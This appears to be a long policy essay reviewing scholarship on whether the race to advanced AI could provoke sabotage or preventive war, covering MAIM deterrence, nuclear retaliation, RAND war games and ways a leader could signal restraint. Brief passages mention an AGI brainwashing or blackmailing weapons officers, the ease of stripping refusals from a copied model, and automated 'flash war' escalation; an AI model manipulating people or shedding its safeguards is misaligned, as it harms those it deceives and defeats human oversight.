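| Rival's chance of dominance after sabotage | Highest acceptable risk of war, if war is as bad as domination | Highest acceptable risk, if war is five times as bad |
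|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 3.8% |
| 35% | 4.6% | 0.6% |

A government that thinks it can keep the conflict limited will therefore attack over a project that could never justify a war. If the government is wrong about keeping the conflict limited, the attack may still lead to war.

### Where the line lies

Deterrence is easier when the other side knows what it must not do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours preventing the development of advanced AI altogether, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that an intelligence recursion comes too late to serve as the red line, because very little time might remain between acceptable use of AI and a decisive advantage. An earlier line would be hard to draw because a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also good at AI research. Developers also often can't predict what a new model will be able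 to do, and they can extend its abilities after training it.

A state could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seems worth an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. A rival that waits to act until AI research no longer involves humans may have trouble telling when that happens.

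Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Russia does not know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

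In both examples, everyone agrees that the act is hostile, and the only uncertainty is how the other side will respond. Training an AI model, by contrast, is legal and commercially useful. Each government would judge for itself when a rival's work had become a threat, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether it had.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, mild attacks could show a rival which activities the attacker will not tolerate. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because a government that cannot tell who damaged its project, or whether anyone did, will not learn what it should stop doing.

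MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power in one place. Outsiders could detect these activities more easily, but a government would find it harder to justify attacking a project that might still be years from any military use. An earlier line would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

### What outsiders can see

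Jason Ross Arnold examines the monitoring problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A rival can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

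A state could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's AI program. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and think China was racing to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design that put China far ahead.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one project in ten is attempting a recursion, and spies flag 80 per cent of those projects but also 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Among 100 projects, they would raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. If inspections meant that spies flagged only 5 per cent of harmless projects, just over a third of alarms would still be false.

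Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on LessWrong, expects them to recognise it only in hindsight, which would give them a reason to act early. Arnold fears that this could lead to a spiral in which each government would expect an attack as soon as its rival thought it was close to the threshold, and so would want to attack first.

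Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that governments would be suspicious even without MAIM, but a policy of attacking dangerous projects makes each false alarm more harmful. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that such a policy could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

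Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't make a believable threat against a project it can't see, and under this plan it needs that threat to get inspections. The state could threaten something else of value instead, but that would bring the two countries closer to a wider war.

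### How much time sabotage buys

MIRI expects most sabotage to delay a project without ending it, since developers could repair the damage or restore an earlier saved version of their work. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, had seen war games in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both countries continued their projects, but more slowly. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

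Defenders of MAIM answer that advanced computing is still concentrated in a few places and would take a lot of time and money to protect or move. Delaney adds that a government might not dare to use its AI for military purposes if it suspected a rival had tampered with it. Sabotage could then reduce the value of a project even without stopping it.

The value of a delay depends on how far behind the attacker is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. A six-month delay to American work could let China catch up, unless the United States slowed China's work by as much in return. Russia has no comparable project, so the same delay would only postpone the outcome it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country in Russia's position might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope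 of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is not an encouraging precedent. Threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and the strikes of June 2025 delayed the programme by two years at most. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Sabotage that works only some of the time may not deter a state. Suppose a project costs 10 and success would be worth 100. If a rival has a 50% chance of stopping it, its expected value is still 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so the state should go ahead. The threat of sabotage would deter the state only if sabotage worked more than nine times in ten. Rehman and his co-authors made the underlying point that a state that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because both lose the project.

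An attacker could make the threat stronger by promising to damage more than the project. MIRI distinguishes this kind of punishment, which makes a state regret an act even if it succeeds, from denial, which makes the act likely to fail. Punishment deters more but brings a much higher risk of war. This trade-off is the hardest problem for MAIM, because a threat mild enough to be believable may be too mild to stop a state that expects to win everything.

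Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. This aim is more modest and more realistic than preventing a bid for dominance.

### Threatening a nuclear power

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each might be able to deter the other from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of nuclear threat to show that vague warnings work. If that threat has protected the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres.

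Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments will change their minds about what force is acceptable once they understand what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act, and sabotage as self-defence. Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down, because its public cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China. But he notes that leaders may not want to look weak and might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff.

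In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues took a position between these two. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself rapidly. If that is right, the threat becomes believable only late in the rival's AI development, when sabotage has the least time to work. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues add that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

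A threat also deters only if the rival expects to be left alone when it complies. TIME's op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* supports MAIM and describes it partly as a way to keep a strategic advantage and restrict rivals' ambitions. The op-ed calls for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities while it strengthens its own AI industry. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States would sabotage their projects whatever they did. Although MAIM is meant to solve one commitment problem, it creates another, because each side would have to promise not to use sabotage to get ahead and nobody could enforce that promise.

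### Rushing to finish first

*The Nuclear Fallacy*, which the Lowy Institute published in January 2026, argues that deterrence cannot stop the AI race. It predicts that states will rush even when they think the result is unsafe, as does Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later draft of *The Suicide Region*.

This is a strong objection to relying on fear of disaster, but it is weaker against MAIM. In Tan's model, a state can only deploy its AI or wait, whereas MAIM adds a third choice, stopping its rival. In the earlier example, going first was worth −30 and going second −80. Suppose a state that expected its rival to deploy could try to sabotage the rival's project. The attempt would lower its own payoff by 2, and success would otherwise leave both states at 0. Waiting and sabotaging would then be better than rushing if sabotage worked more than 65 per cent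 of the time.

If each state lost 2,000 in a disaster instead of 200, sabotage would need to work only 6.5 per cent of the time. A worse disaster therefore gives a state more reason not to rush, unlike in Tan's model. But the calculation leaves out retaliation, which could easily outweigh the benefit when the rival has nuclear weapons.

Mazarr's objection to the nuclear comparison is harder to answer. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two work differently and say critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. But if two states have vulnerable projects, the one that strikes first may pull ahead, which gives each a reason for pre-emptive war.

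### Hiding and protecting AI projects

States that fear sabotage have good reason to hide their projects, spread them over many sites or protect them more heavily. Wildeford and Delaney describe a possible American strategy that combines these measures with a promise of massive retaliation. The strategy is risky but would keep open the chance of winning the race. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller also want AI industries that are harder to disrupt, though their aim is to make an attack pointless.

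If MAIM drives projects into hiding, it could create the conditions in which Debs and Monteiro's model predicts mistaken attacks. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to treat heavy protection of an AI project as a warning. This might discourage some states from adding it, but it could also bring an attack forward. A state that can disrupt a project this year but not next year will lose power even if the AI itself has not improved, so it has the same reason to act early as any declining state.

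Ordinary security measures make the warning harder to interpret. A company may protect its models because it fears criminals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself argues for keeping advanced AI away from terrorists. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rival governments can still see what a project is doing. But security weak enough to let in Chinese intelligence may also let in others.

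### The odds of MAIM working

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with China trying to stop an American project. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent.

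The result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 51 per cent if each step had a probability of 80 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if each had a probability of 50 per cent. Delaney's measure of success, a six-month delay, is also modest, since it would not necessarily prevent the United States from reaching superintelligence alone. There is also little sign yet of the behaviour MAIM predicts. In April 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop each other's AI progress.

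Delaney argues that whether governments should want MAIM to work depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how far extra time would help make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks AI will be uncontrollable without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but those who think American developers can make it safe would see much less reason to leave their data centres open to attack.

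## Could AI shift power enough to cause war? (2025 to 2026)

Delaney's estimate depends first on how much power Chinese leaders expect to lose. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined such expectations by applying preventive-war theory to AI. They asked what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, without trying to settle whether AGI is technically possible. They used three scenarios to explore how the pressure to act early could end in war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and thought a state more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

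### When an attack becomes tempting

Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well the available ways of stopping it would work, what the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes a peace in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands, the outcome the declining state fears in Fearon's 1995 model. In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from a later version of the study.

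Fearon's model fixes whether a rival would exploit a shift in power, but real governments have to estimate how likely that is, and the estimate matters as much as the size of the shift. A state that sees a one-in-ten chance that its rival would exploit AGI expects to lose a tenth as much by waiting as a state that is sure of it.

An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the first state to reach AGI will keep its lead, and that force can prevent this without setting off a general war. Each belief is plausible by itself, but a government has to hold all of them, which is one reason to expect war to be unlikely.

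Clark points out that leaders can't prepare for AGI unless they understand what it could do, but that government advisers who help them understand it may also give them more reason to attack.

RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches nearly the same conclusions, but it compares the chances of preventive attacks, while the working paper compared the chances of preventive war. An attack could be a missile strike or cyberattack that both sides manage to keep limited, so war can be unlikely even if governments attack each other's data centres. Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, defines preventive attack just as broadly in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, including sabotage, assassination and threats against AI researchers or investors.

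### Nuclear retaliation after AGI

How far AGI could shift power between great powers depends mainly on whether they could still destroy each other's cities. Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that they could, and that nuclear weapons have already broken the link between a country's size and its safety. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but now none of those three countries can safely invade it.

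Fearon compares past conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can throw the other even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can still win. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not change this.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the owner of AGI would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them on their way. Fearon doubts that it could do either. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores and destroy them at almost the same time. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60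 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each submarine, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy several cities.

The attacker could not be sure of these percentages either. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real opponent, so even a very intelligent system would have no test results for estimating its chance of success. The defender can make the problem harder by using decoys or by choosing at random where to send its forces, a choice the attacker could not predict however intelligent its system was.

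Hackers might instead disable the systems that carry orders to nuclear forces. The effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before those systems recovered. Governments could also isolate the systems more strictly from outside networks and rely on printed tables of random codes.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors that track them. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release them from ships near ports. Russia has already been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, partly because it was worried about American missile defences.

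*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post, argues the opposite. If AI made large structures in space cheap and sped up military research, a state might be able to track submarines and mobile launchers, hit them precisely enough to kill few civilians, and shoot down missiles fired in retaliation. Neither the strike nor the defence would have to be perfect, because the defence could stop most of the warheads that survived the strike. If the rival had 300 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 15, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let through one or two, a risk that a reckless leader might accept.

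This calculation assumes that the rival leaves its forces as they are. Fearon expects it to respond, and many of the countermeasures he describes look simpler than a worldwide network of satellites and interceptors. Russia, for example, could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. He also notes that turning an AI's designs into working weapons would require factories, budgets and training, which would give the rival time. Fearon has the better argument on whether AGI would end nuclear vulnerability for good, but his arguments are less helpful for a period in which one side builds new weapons faster than the other can adapt.

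Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities, or missiles that need no contact after launch, would leave less room to correct a mistake. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker, declining states might let automatic systems decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

Fearon makes one large exception, for an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control a country's weapons. He does not know what that country could do then. He considers this scenario fanciful, and he thinks debate becomes pointless once people assume AGI could have any power that the laws of physics permit. A race would also make little sense in that case, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such powers.

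Fearon's argument also leaves room for smaller wars. AGI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a nuclear power. He worries about a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to missiles. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross ground where better sensors can find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI for deception and cyber resilience, which would also help them survive an attack. But a few months' advantage might be enough to take an island, and leaders might expect the fighting to stay limited. By Powell's condition, a moderate shift in power could then make war unavoidable.

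### How sure a leader would have to be

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if no such strike is possible. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces, even if its information was incomplete. He adds that the Cold War powers had years to work out their ideas about deterrence, while the situation in AI can change within weeks.

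Powell's reasoning shows how strong such a belief would have to be. Suppose two very patient states dispute a good worth 100, and the rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today. If AGI allows a disarming strike, the rising state will be certain to win a later war, which would destroy only 10 per cent of the good. If AGI does not allow one, nothing will change.

Let q be the declining state's estimate of the chance that AGI will allow the strike. If a war today would destroy half of the good, it is worth 35 to the declining state and 15 to its rival. Later, the rising state could secure 90 by force with AGI that allows the strike, and 15 otherwise. The most the declining state can hope to keep by waiting is therefore

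100 − [90q + 15(1 − q)] = 85 − 75q.

This falls below 35 once q exceeds two-thirds. The same calculation for other levels of damage gives these results:

| Share of the good that a war today would destroy | How sure the declining state must be before war is certain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 90% | no belief is strong enough |

Mueller and Brundage are therefore right about an attack that leaders expect to do little damage, since a modest suspicion could be enough to prompt one. Their point is much weaker for a deliberate nuclear war, because a leader would have to be almost certain that a rival was about to achieve something nobody has tested. The table is also based on the assumption that a war today would permanently settle the matter, which a few strikes on data centres would not do.

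Fearon sees more danger of a pre-emptive strike in a crisis that has already begun, and Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears could make states quick to attack.

Even without a disarming strike, a decisive strategic advantage would make a state's promises harder to believe. States that break treaties usually risk sanctions, lost trade and fewer allies. A state that could impose its will on everyone could ignore these risks, so its rival would have to rely on its goodwill. A rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would be less helpless, at least in defending its most important interests.

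### How long a lead would last

A rival has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up soon. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would last by simulating economic competition between a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions. Depending on the assumptions, either the follower catches up, because the technology spreads or the leader cannot expand quickly enough, or even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

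A leader's advantage in AI can grow even if the AI does not improve itself. A leader whose AI is widely used learns from that use and can improve the AI. It can also spend its profits on more data centres than the follower can afford. For example, a leader that starts 5 per cent ahead would be about half a per cent ahead after ten years if the gap shrank by a fifth each year, but 69 per cent ahead if it grew by 30 per cent each year.

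After the first year, however, the gap is 4 per cent in one case and 6.5 per cent in the other, a difference that a rival could easily miss. The RAND study finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is still small. A follower that acts this early will often not know whether the lead would have faded by itself. The action could be investment or trade policy, but the same reasoning also supports sabotage.

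Theft could shorten a country's lead in AI. In 2025 Brundage judged that leading AI companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their work. If America stayed ahead, he expected other states to follow closely, limited mainly by how much computing power they had. Poor security might therefore reduce the fear of permanent dominance, though it also makes AI easier for others to misuse.

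Economic dominance also differs from military dominance. Fearon's example of North Korea shows that a much richer country may still be unable to coerce a small nuclear power. But states can lose influence over trade, technology and allies without facing invasion. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence in this wider sense. Leaders may care a great deal about such losses, though they are less likely to risk nuclear war over them than over national survival.

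### How quickly it could come

If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up, and the pressure to attack falls. In 2025, the contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagreed widely about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

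Since then, expectations have moved towards Brundage's. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The same month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

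The best openly released models at the end of 2026 are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American ones. If the pace of AI progress doubles, a six-month gap represents as much improvement as a one-year gap did before.

Bas and Coe's first model gives a rough idea of how such forecasts could affect a government that believed them. With the numbers used earlier, a declining state attacks if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance each period that its rival's probability of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.9. Even the forecasters' lowest figure is well above that. But the forecasters were predicting what AI will be able to do, and a state needs time to turn that ability into military power. The 11 per cent threshold also assumes that each side's losses from war would be fairly small. If they were three times as large, no chance of a breakthrough would be high enough to justify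 an attack. Faster progress is therefore more likely to encourage limited attacks than a general war.

### The danger of not knowing

Kreps argues in her chapter that the long period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because each side assumes the worst while it doesn't know what its rival has or intends. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI makes such uncertainty worse because outsiders can't measure its progress the way they can count missiles.

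Her remedy is to move quickly and openly. Governments would need to see enough, such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use, to adjust their expectations gradually, but they would not need to share their models. She also hopes AGI would help by simulating crises and showing leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or a threat. If several governments used similar simulations, they might form similar expectations and make fewer mistakes.

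The openness she assumes only partly exists. Leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Companies have a commercial reason to hide the information that would reassure a foreign government, and that government may suspect that the reason is military.

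Brundage doubts that moving faster is safer. He points out that companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for months, while outside testers now often get days or weeks. Militaries under the same pressure might automate more of their decisions. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other and do serious damage before any person can intervene.

Fearon's chapter also gives a reason to doubt the simulations. Wars between nuclear powers are too rare and too different from each other to test a forecast against, so leaders would find it hard to tell a good prediction from a misleading one. Agreeing on a forecast would not make two governments safe if the forecast were wrong.

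Uncertainty can also discourage war. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already penetrated its systems, so that both sides expected to win. Fearon thinks the fear of hidden penetration could make leaders less confident in any complicated operation, and so less willing to start one. The effect depends on whether leaders suspect the weakness, since they may hesitate if they worry about it all the time but will be overconfident if they have never considered it.

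### What an attack could stop

An attacker could target many parts of AI development. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. A state has to pay to protect these in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever remains weak. RAND's later version of the Burdette and Demelash study recommends dispersing and hardening data centres, and having enough of them that losing a few would not matter.

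Poor odds deter an attacker only if it would lose a lot by trying. Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 if an AI project succeeds, and would lose 1 by launching a cyberattack. If the attack has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the project, it would save the rival 5 on average, which is more than the 1 it loses, so the rival should try. Defenders would have to reduce the chance to below 1 per cent to deter it. Almost every part of a conventional invasion involves heavy losses, but a state may lose very little by trying to hack a company.

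Governments could threaten to retaliate instead. Mueller thinks they would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's own AI industry. Such threats work better against attacks whose source is clear, such as missile strikes, than against sabotage that could be mistaken for an accident.

China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and try to use them more effectively. A state with this plan would rather spy on a laboratory than destroy it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But copying appeals only to a state that expects to have time for it, so faster progress could make China less content to follow.

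AI sites could also be attacked in a war that began for other reasons. Mueller's example is a conflict over Taiwan, in which either side might hit the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Most past attacks on nuclear facilities happened during wars already under way, so a data centre is probably more likely to be attacked in such a war than in peacetime.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

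Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies is surprising at first, because the shift in power can be the same size whether a state is about to lose the race to AGI or about to lose its monopoly on it. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and being the only one with AGI would raise a state's chance of winning a war to 0.9. If a state is about to lose the race, its rival's chance will rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If a state has won the race, it becomes the declining state when its rival is about to build AGI too, and the rival's chance will rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Both shifts are 0.4, and by Powell's condition either one makes war certain if fighting would destroy less than about 29 per cent of what is at stake.

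Other variables could still make the second case more dangerous. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while one trying to stop a rival's project has to guess. The state with AGI may also be better at finding a rival's projects and expect less damage from retaliation. This would match Schub's finding about dominant powers and weak states seeking nuclear weapons.

The American atomic monopoly ended peacefully, which suggests that a shift in power from AI need not cause war. But the American arsenal was small, so the case does not show what a stronger monopolist would do. The Soviet Union also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. If Fearon is right, a state with a monopoly on AGI would face a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That state would also have milder choices than war, such as quiet sabotage or using its lead to grow richer.

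Some American analysts already want to prepare for the use of force. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a former White House official, said that the United States should start preparing for scenarios in which it had to take extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI, which could include espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He wanted the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others to begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Preparation does not always lead to an attack. The United States made plans against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked it. But hearing such proposals would give the Chinese government more reason to hide its projects.

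### Advising a president in a simulated crisis

A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots gives some idea of how advisers might argue in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, players had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI and asked the government for direct support.

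The players had trouble judging whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage. To speed up American companies, they often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations, and some considered giving laboratories access to classified data.

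The players' advice depended on whether they thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

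Players with the same information gave different advice, which supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs. Their advice is weak evidence about how often governments would choose to attack, because the scenario was invented and the players would not have to live with the consequences. The players could also try to win the race, a choice that Fearon's and Powell's models leave out.

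## Making a leader's restraint believable (2026)

A government that expects to lead in AI could try to reduce a rival's fear on its own, without waiting for a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and restraint as not trampling rivals even if US AI made it easy. They argue that governments should weigh demonstrating restraint against the alternatives, but don't claim that it is the best way to prevent a war.

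The policy would be for America's own benefit, since a preventive war would greatly harm the United States even if it won. Most of the proposed measures apply to the government, although private companies build the AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government already buys AI from these companies, and that foreign governments may not see much difference between the companies and the government. When an AI system from Google's DeepMind beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

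### Why an expensive gesture proves little

Governments often try to show good intentions by spending on gestures of goodwill. Suppose the United States would lose 30 if its rival launched a preventive war. An aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival cannot tell which type it faces, but would call off its attack if it saw the United States spend 20 on such a gesture.

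A restrained government would make the gesture, because losing 20 is better than losing 30. But an aggressive government would have even more reason to, since it could lose 20, avoid the war and then gain 50. Only a loss of more than 80 would deter it, and a restrained government would not accept a loss of more than 30. Patell and Guest prove more generally that no loss accepted in advance can distinguish the two.

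A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better. If domination would bring a penalty of 60, even an aggressive government would lose by dominating. Both kinds of government would make and keep the promise, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. In terms of Powell's condition, the penalty lowers what the rising state can secure by force after the shift, while the gesture leaves that amount unchanged.

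Finding a large enough penalty is hard, because a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over with the help of AI. Patell and Guest also worry that a government's aims could change because of an election or because the prospect of overwhelming power tempts the people in charge.

Suppose the rival would lose 30 from a war and 100 from being trampled. It should attack if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance of being trampled. If each American presidential election had a 10 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent after three elections and 34 per cent after four. A promise that relied only on good intentions would then fail after about twelve years, which might be long enough if the rival expected to catch up sooner. A large enough penalty would avoid this problem because it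 would also restrain an aggressive government elected later.

### Promises, appointments and laws

Private assurances are easy to give, so Patell and Guest expect them to have little effect by themselves. Regular talks would at least let the United States repeat its assurances after a change of government and find out whether its rival believed them. Appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty has a similar weakness, because nobody has held the kind of power in question and an official's past conduct is therefore weak evidence of how they would use it.

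A public promise adds some penalty for breaking it, because America's reputation would suffer. But a dominant United States could ignore foreign disapproval, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gained from it.

Patell and Guest would also give Congress more control over the decision to strike first. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress, and the Trump administration said it did not need approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. Any new law would need careful wording, because a strike with AI weapons might take an hour and involve no soldiers. A 2014 bill would not have covered such a strike, since it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Existing law also lets a president tell only a handful of congressional leaders about some secret operations.

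Such laws would make a sudden attack somewhat harder, so they are more than statements of good intentions. But a later Congress could repeal them, and a foreign government couldn't tell from the text whether officials obeyed them. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have them soon.

### Restraint built into AI and weapons

AI companies write documents, called model specifications, that describe how they want their systems to behave. The United States could have them add a rule that the AI must respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help violate it. If the AI always followed this rule, the government could not use it to violate another country's sovereignty, whatever the government's intentions were.

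Current training methods cannot guarantee that an AI will always refuse to design weapons, and anyone who holds a copy of the model can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the model, and that the United States had no other powerful AI in a secret data centre. Even an AI that always refused might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

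The rule would also have to survive when the AI helped build its successor. Patell and Guest warn that a rule nobody could remove could be dangerous, because it would hinder developers if they needed to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1987 that weapons could have built-in limits. An "active shield" would fire only in response to an attack. This would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up a large part of the American arsenal and the rival was sure that the United States was not also building ordinary ones. Each side would also have reason to look for ways to fool the shields' sensors.

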